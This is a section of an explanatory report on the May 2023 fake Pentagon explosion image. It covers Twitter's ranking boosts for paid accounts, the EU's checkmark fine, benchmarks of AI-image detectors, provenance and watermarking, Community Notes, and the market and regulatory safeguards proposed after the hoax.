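On 5 January 2023, Twitter began giving priority to posts from verified accounts, saying it wanted users to see content that was "relevant, credible, and safe". On 31 March, it revealed some of the mechanism by publishing part of the code that chooses and orders posts in the "For You" timeline. Bekavac and Mayer (2026) examined how this code changed over time, though their audit mainly concerns a later version.

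The system ranks posts by a score based on how likely the viewer is to like them, reply to them or engage in other ways. In the March 2023 code, the default settings multiplied the score of a paying author's post by 4 for viewers who followed the author and by 2 for other viewers. Among the author's followers, a post scoring 0.1 would rise to 0.4 and rank above a non-paying author's post scoring 0.3. A separate recommendation service in the 2023 code placed posts by blue-check accounts ahead of all others by default.

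The code that Twitter published in July 2023 gave verified authors another advantage. A post could usually reach a user who did not follow its author only if it had some connection to that user's network, such as a like from someone the user followed. Verified authors were exempt from this requirement by default. Because the code was published two months after the image spread, the exemption may not have been in place on 22 May.

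The code Twitter released in March, about seven weeks before the hoax, is good evidence that the company had built a way to give paying accounts more reach. It does not show how many more people saw any particular post. Twitter could change the default settings without publishing the new values, and Musk said on the day of the release that the algorithm would change every 24 to 48 hours. Even if the multipliers were still in force in May, a score four times as high does not mean four times as many views, because the effect depends on which other posts are competing for the same place, and many of those may also have come from paying accounts.

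Bloomberg Feed had few followers, so it could have gained little from the higher multiplier, which applied only to them. The lower multiplier applied to everyone else and could have mattered more, but only if the system had already picked the post as a candidate for their timelines. Bekavac and Mayer describe both multipliers as applying to blue-check authors. If grey-check accounts did not get them, the ranking system favoured paid accounts repeating the rumour over Arlington's denial. Twitter's records of how each viewer came to see a post could settle this, but the company has not published them for that morning.

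The code that X published in September 2025 no longer contains working multipliers of this kind. A badge can still affect ranking through the scoring model, but the published code does not include that model, so it does not show whether a badge raises or lowers a score. In January 2026, X released a rewritten system that Bekavac and Mayer did not examine. The European consumer organisation BEUC (2026) complained in July that X still seems to boost paying accounts, including ones promoting dubious investments, but offered no measurements.

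### The European Union's decision on the badge

Regulators have focused on what the badge leads people to believe. In July 2024, the European Commission issued preliminary findings that X's blue checks were "dark patterns", or designs that mislead users (Fortune, 2024). It said that users found it harder to judge whether an account was authentic because anyone could become "verified" by subscribing. According to Verdict, X later tried to avoid a fine by publishing a notice that subscribers received the badge "regardless of perceived notability".

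On 5 December 2025, the European Commission fined X €120 million under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act* (Bellissens, 2026) lists three breaches, which concerned the misleading checkmark, X's advertising archive and researchers' access to data. The decision did not deal with ranking, so it does not support the claim that paid accounts got extra reach. Its reasoning about the badge fits the blue check of May 2023, but it does not show that the badge misled anyone about the Pentagon.

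X and Musk have challenged the fine at the EU's General Court. heise online's *Elon Musk's X takes action against EU million-euro fine for DSA violations* (2026) lists three cases filed on 16 February 2026, while The Record's *Musk and X launch legal appeal against EU’s record €120 million fine* reports four listings. In March, X proposed changes to the checkmark, and the Commission promised to assess them. Neither side disclosed the details, according to The News' *X offers changes to blue checkmarks to EU* (2026).

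The European Commission accepted a plan from X on 16 July, but its announcement, *Commission accepts X's action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026), covers only advertising and researchers' access to data. Two weeks later, BEUC wrote that the badge looked the same as when the site was called Twitter and that subscriptions started at $3 a month. At that price, running a fake account costs less than half what it did in May 2023, which further weakens Musk's argument that the fee keeps impostors away.

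## Proposed safeguards for markets, platforms and emergency services

Share prices fell for only about four minutes after the first headlines at 10:06. To prevent the dip, a safeguard would have had to discredit the image beforehand, or stop the headlines or calm traders within those four minutes. If the 8:42 post is genuine, there were 84 minutes to discredit the image before the first headlines, but few people had seen it by then.

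### Flaws in the picture

In 2023, anyone who looked closely at the image could see errors in the fence and the building. This check needed no special software and took less than four minutes, but it worked only because the generator had produced these errors.

Image generators now make fewer telltale flaws. *A Benchmark Dataset for MLLM-Generated Image Detection* (2026) describes these flaws as much weaker in pictures from two recent models, GPT Image2 and Nano Banana2. *Seeing Is No Longer Believing* explains that current tools also let users redraw one part of a picture and keep the rest. A hoaxer who noticed a badly drawn fence could therefore replace it. Some models look up real images of a place before drawing it, which makes a fake less likely to show the wrong building.

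People are not keeping up with improvements in the models that make fakes. *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026) cites one study in which people detected far fewer fakes when more advanced models had made them, and a large cross-country study in which people often did no better than chance.

Detection software has a similar problem. *AIGI-26* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors on images from 26 generators released in 2025 and 2026, mixed with an equal number of real photographs. *WildAIGC-Bench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used 600 AI-generated or edited images that had circulated publicly, many of them as evidence for false claims, and 638 genuine photographs of similar subjects. *The Synthetic Media Shift* (Chrysidis, Papadopoulos and Papadopoulos, 2026) took about 21,700 images from posts on X and compared results by year. Random guessing would score 50 percent in all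 three tests.

| Source | Images | Judge | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ding and colleagues | 26 recent generators | 15 ready-made detectors | About 50% for most |
| Ding and colleagues | The same | Best detector after training on this collection | 88.5% |
| Yu and colleagues | Fakes found in circulation | Ten specialised image detectors | 58.0% on average |
| Yu and colleagues | The same | Eight general-purpose AI models | 73.1% on average, 79.2% for the best |
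| Chrysidis and colleagues | Posts from early 2023 | The detector RINE | 74.2% |
| Chrysidis and colleagues | Posts from late 2025 | The detector RINE | 54.0% |

Most of the ready-made detectors failed because they accepted almost every image as real. One of them, AIDE, recognized 99.3 percent of the real photographs but caught only 0.1 percent of the fakes. After training on a twentieth of the collection, it judged 87.1 percent of the remaining images correctly. Detectors can therefore catch up with new generators, but only after someone gathers examples and retrains them, and a hoaxer can use a new generator on the day it is released.

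General-purpose models did better partly because they could draw on general knowledge. Kimi-K3, for example, rejected a picture of the Hollywood sign on fire partly on the grounds that the sign had survived the fire in question. No model has such information in the first minutes of a new event. But a model could still compare the 2023 image with the Pentagon's actual appearance, so it might well reject the image today.

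False alarms limit how a platform could use any of these tools. The best model in the test by Yu and colleagues, Gemini-3.8-Flash, caught 60 percent of the fakes and wrongly flagged 1.6 percent of the photographs. If 100 of every 10,000 pictures posted during an emergency were fake, the model would flag 60 fakes and about 155 genuine photographs, so nearly three-quarters of its warnings would be wrong. A platform could use the warnings to decide which pictures a person should check first, but if it blocked every flagged picture, most of the blocked pictures would be real.

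Software is even less help in identifying which generator made a fake image. *Findings of the Counter Turing Test* (Roy, Imanpour and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest in which the best entry scored only 0.50 out of 1 at this task, with five older generators to choose from.

### Other pictures and witnesses

Nick Waters's other test was whether anyone else had pictures of the explosion or had seen it. This test doesn't depend on the quality of the image, so it can be used even when a fake is too realistic to spot by eye.

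However, a hoaxer can now fake the missing corroborating pictures. According to *Seeing Is No Longer Believing*, Google's Nano Banana Pro accepts up to 14 reference images and can keep five characters consistent across pictures. One person could plausibly make a dozen views of the same smoke and post them from different accounts. If pictures agree because they were made from the same reference images, their agreement is weak evidence that anything happened.

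Half of Waters's test still holds. A real explosion will produce many pictures, so a single uncorroborated picture is good evidence of a hoax. But many pictures no longer show that an event is real unless they come from people who could not easily have coordinated, such as television crews, reporters already in the building and local residents whose social media accounts go back years. It now makes more sense to count independent sources than images.

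Checking for other pictures is least useful in the first few minutes. Even after a real explosion, few people would have posted pictures within four minutes, so a trader who took the 10:06 headline as fresh news could conclude little from their absence. A trader who traced the claim to the 8:42 post would have had much better reason to doubt it, because more than an hour had passed without a second picture.

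### Signed and marked images

Content provenance records where a file came from instead of looking for signs of fakery. Under C2PA, the main open standard, a camera or program records how it made the picture, for example that an AI model generated it. It computes a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the image, and signs the record and the hash with a secret cryptographic key. The viewer's software recomputes the hash and checks the signature against the signer's certificate. If both checks pass, the viewer knows who signed the file and that nobody has changed it since. Editing programs that support the standard add a signed record of their own changes.

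Truepic, which makes software that signs photographs as they are taken, and Adobe, which builds provenance records into its editing programs, both advocate provenance. Both have products to sell, but their argument is good. Better image generators do not make signatures easier to forge, so provenance systems do not need the constant retraining that detectors do. A news agency that received a signed photograph from Arlington would have solid evidence of how it was made.

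A missing signature doesn't show that a picture is fake. Taking a screenshot, converting a file or uploading it to a platform can all remove the signed record, so many genuine photographs have none. If traders had checked the Pentagon picture and found no signature, they would have learned very little. A valid signature doesn't show that the caption is true either, since someone could post a signed photograph of a different fire and say it was the Pentagon.

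Some companies also hide a watermark in an image's pixels, so it does not depend on data attached to the file. *Seeing Is No Longer Believing* cites a July 2026 case in which Google's watermark detector helped debunk a fake photograph of a senator in hospital. It also cites a method that researchers presented the following month for removing such watermarks.

The European Union now requires providers of AI generators to mark their output as AI-generated in a form that software can read. The duty took effect on 2 August 2026, Euronews reported in *AI-generated label becomes mandatory in the EU for companies* (2026). Generators already on the market had a grace period until 2 December, according to Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026). Providers that do not comply risk a fine of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The European Commission's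 code of practice on how to mark output is voluntary.

It is too early to know how well companies will comply. The duty should make careless hoaxers easier to expose, but careful ones could remove the mark or run a downloaded model, such as Alibaba's Qwen-Image 2.1, outside any company's controls. Even a visible label may not be enough. The fabricated video of a bridge collapse in Chongqing carried one, and the authorities still detained the person who published it.

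The two headlines at 10:06 contained no image, so signatures and marks could have helped only indirectly, by making someone doubt the picture earlier.

### Community Notes and public vigilance

Chirag Shah, who studies information systems at the University of Washington, argued for community vigilance after the hoax. Events that morning give his argument some support, because Waters and other users questioned the picture before any official did.

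Organised groups of volunteers are slower and make many mistakes. Elmas (2026), in *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May — For Now*, studied a Reddit forum whose members judge whether pictures and videos are real. After 12 hours of discussion, the group was right about 72 percent of 285 test posts. It missed 24 of the 119 fakes and wrongly called 55 of the 166 real items AI-generated, an error that became more common over the year. In an emergency, people who have learned to expect fakes may also dismiss real pictures of an explosion. About 70 percent of the group's reasoning relied on how an item looked or sounded, and only 4 percent involved tracing it to its source, which is the more reliable check.

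Twitter's Community Notes, which existed before the hoax, lets volunteers propose corrections to posts and publishes a correction only if raters who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. On 30 May 2023, eight days after the hoax, Twitter began testing notes that attach to an image and appear on other posts containing the same one. PetaPixel's *Twitter Expands Crowdsourced Fact-Checking Following Phony Viral Photo* (2023) and Popular Science's *Twitter turns to Community Notes to factcheck images* both linked the feature to the Pentagon picture. In its announcement, Twitter did not mention the Pentagon and said only that misleading media, "from AI-generated images to manipulated videos", were common. Work on the feature had probably begun before the hoax, since eight days is a short time to build it.

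Gizmodo reported that the test covered only posts with a single image, and Twitter warned that the matching would miss some copies. The feature could have put a warning on Bloomberg Feed's 10:11 post, but not on the text headlines posted five minutes earlier.

Speed is the main difficulty. Chuai, Tian and colleagues (2024), in *Did the Roll-Out of Community Notes Reduce Engagement With Misinformation on X/Twitter?*, found that notes took an average of 2.23 days to appear in the months before the hoax. The fastest took 80 minutes. At that speed, a note on the 8:42 post would have appeared at about 10:02, just before the headlines, but a post that hardly anyone had seen was very unlikely to get a note so quickly. Notes on AI-generated images are still slow to appear. Chrysidis and colleagues put the median delay before anyone proposes a note at 11.7 hours, and only about 30 percent of posts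 with such images get a note that raters agree on.

Researchers disagree about how much notes reduce engagement with misleading posts. Chuai and colleagues found no evidence that introducing them had this effect. After the US launch, retweets of corrected posts fell relative to misleading posts without a published note, but so did retweets of posts that volunteers had marked as accurate. *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online* (Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues, 2025) followed 40,078 posts between March and June 2023. It compared each post that received a note with a weighted mix of posts that had spread in the same way before the note appeared but never received one. After receiving a note, a post gained 46 percent fewer reposts and 13.5 percent fewer views than expected. Over the post's whole life, the reductions were only 11.6 and 5.5 percent,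 because most of the spread had happened before the note appeared.

The two results are compatible. Chuai and colleagues measured total engagement, and their estimate for the US launch had a margin of error of 11 to 53 percent, so they could easily have missed an effect of about 12 percent. Slaughter and colleagues had more detailed data and give the better estimate of a note's effect once it appears. Neither result is evidence that notes could stop a four-minute fall in share prices.

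*Seeing Is No Longer Believing* recommends that platforms prompt users for a source and add temporary friction to unverified visual claims during emergencies. Software can slow posts immediately, so this is one of the few proposals that could work within four minutes. These measures would have to cover text as well to affect the 10:06 headlines, but that would also delay true warnings.

AI systems could also help individual readers judge the news. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2026) followed 67 people for a month as they judged news headlines with images and discussed them with a chatbot that could search the web. Participants' judgements improved by 21 percent on average with the chatbot's help, but when they judged new items alone, their accuracy was 15.3 percent lower in the fourth week than at the start. The study was small, so the size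 of the decline is uncertain, but it found no sign that the conversations taught a lasting skill.

The benefit during the conversations may also be smaller in practice. The researchers removed six of their 55 items because the chatbot misjudged them, so participants got help only on items it had already judged correctly. A web search at 10:06 on 22 May would have returned no fact-check and might have returned the hoax itself.

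### Official accounts

After the hoax, Arlington advised people to follow local authorities. They have the best information, as Captain Hiner's checks showed. But the county's chair admitted that its accounts reach few people, and the view counts from that morning support this.

Hiner posted the denial 16 minutes after the S&P 500 had recovered, so it would have been too late for the market even if it had come from an account with millions of followers. The denial was more useful to broadcasters and to people worried about relatives at the Pentagon, for whom a 20-minute delay mattered less.

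News agencies and trading programs could check a public feed of active incidents, like the list on Hiner's terminal, within seconds, faster than any spokesman could respond. The feed could also mislead them, because a real attack might take a few minutes to appear there, and the Pentagon's own police might respond first.

### Market rules

Gary Gensler, then chair of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, told Congress in September 2023 that existing fraud law covers deception with AI, but that AI would test it. The law applies most clearly when someone bets on a fall in prices and then posts a fake to cause one. It is harder to apply to someone who posts a fake as a joke or for political reasons and never trades, or to accounts that repeat a false report because they believe it. Nobody knows which of these describes the maker of the Pentagon image. Prosecution could deter later hoaxes,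 but it would have come too late to prevent the selling in May 2023. No regulator appears to have brought a case over the image or introduced a rule in response.

The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators across the major economies, cited the episode in its November 2024 report on AI. By August 2026 it was more concerned about cyber risk, which it put first in its letter that month. That order seems right, given how small and brief the fall in stocks was.

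Existing rules halt all trading on US exchanges when the S&P 500 falls 7 percent below the previous day's close, more than 20 times the fall on 22 May. A threshold low enough to have halted trading during the hoax would also halt it on many ordinary days.

Trading firms could protect themselves by waiting for a second source before acting on a headline. Anyone who sold at the low on 22 May and bought back at 10:11 lost money, so firms have some reason to wait. But when the news is true, a firm that waits trades at worse prices than its faster rivals. A second source can also be wrong, as when CNBC and Reuters both repeated the false tariff report in April 2025.
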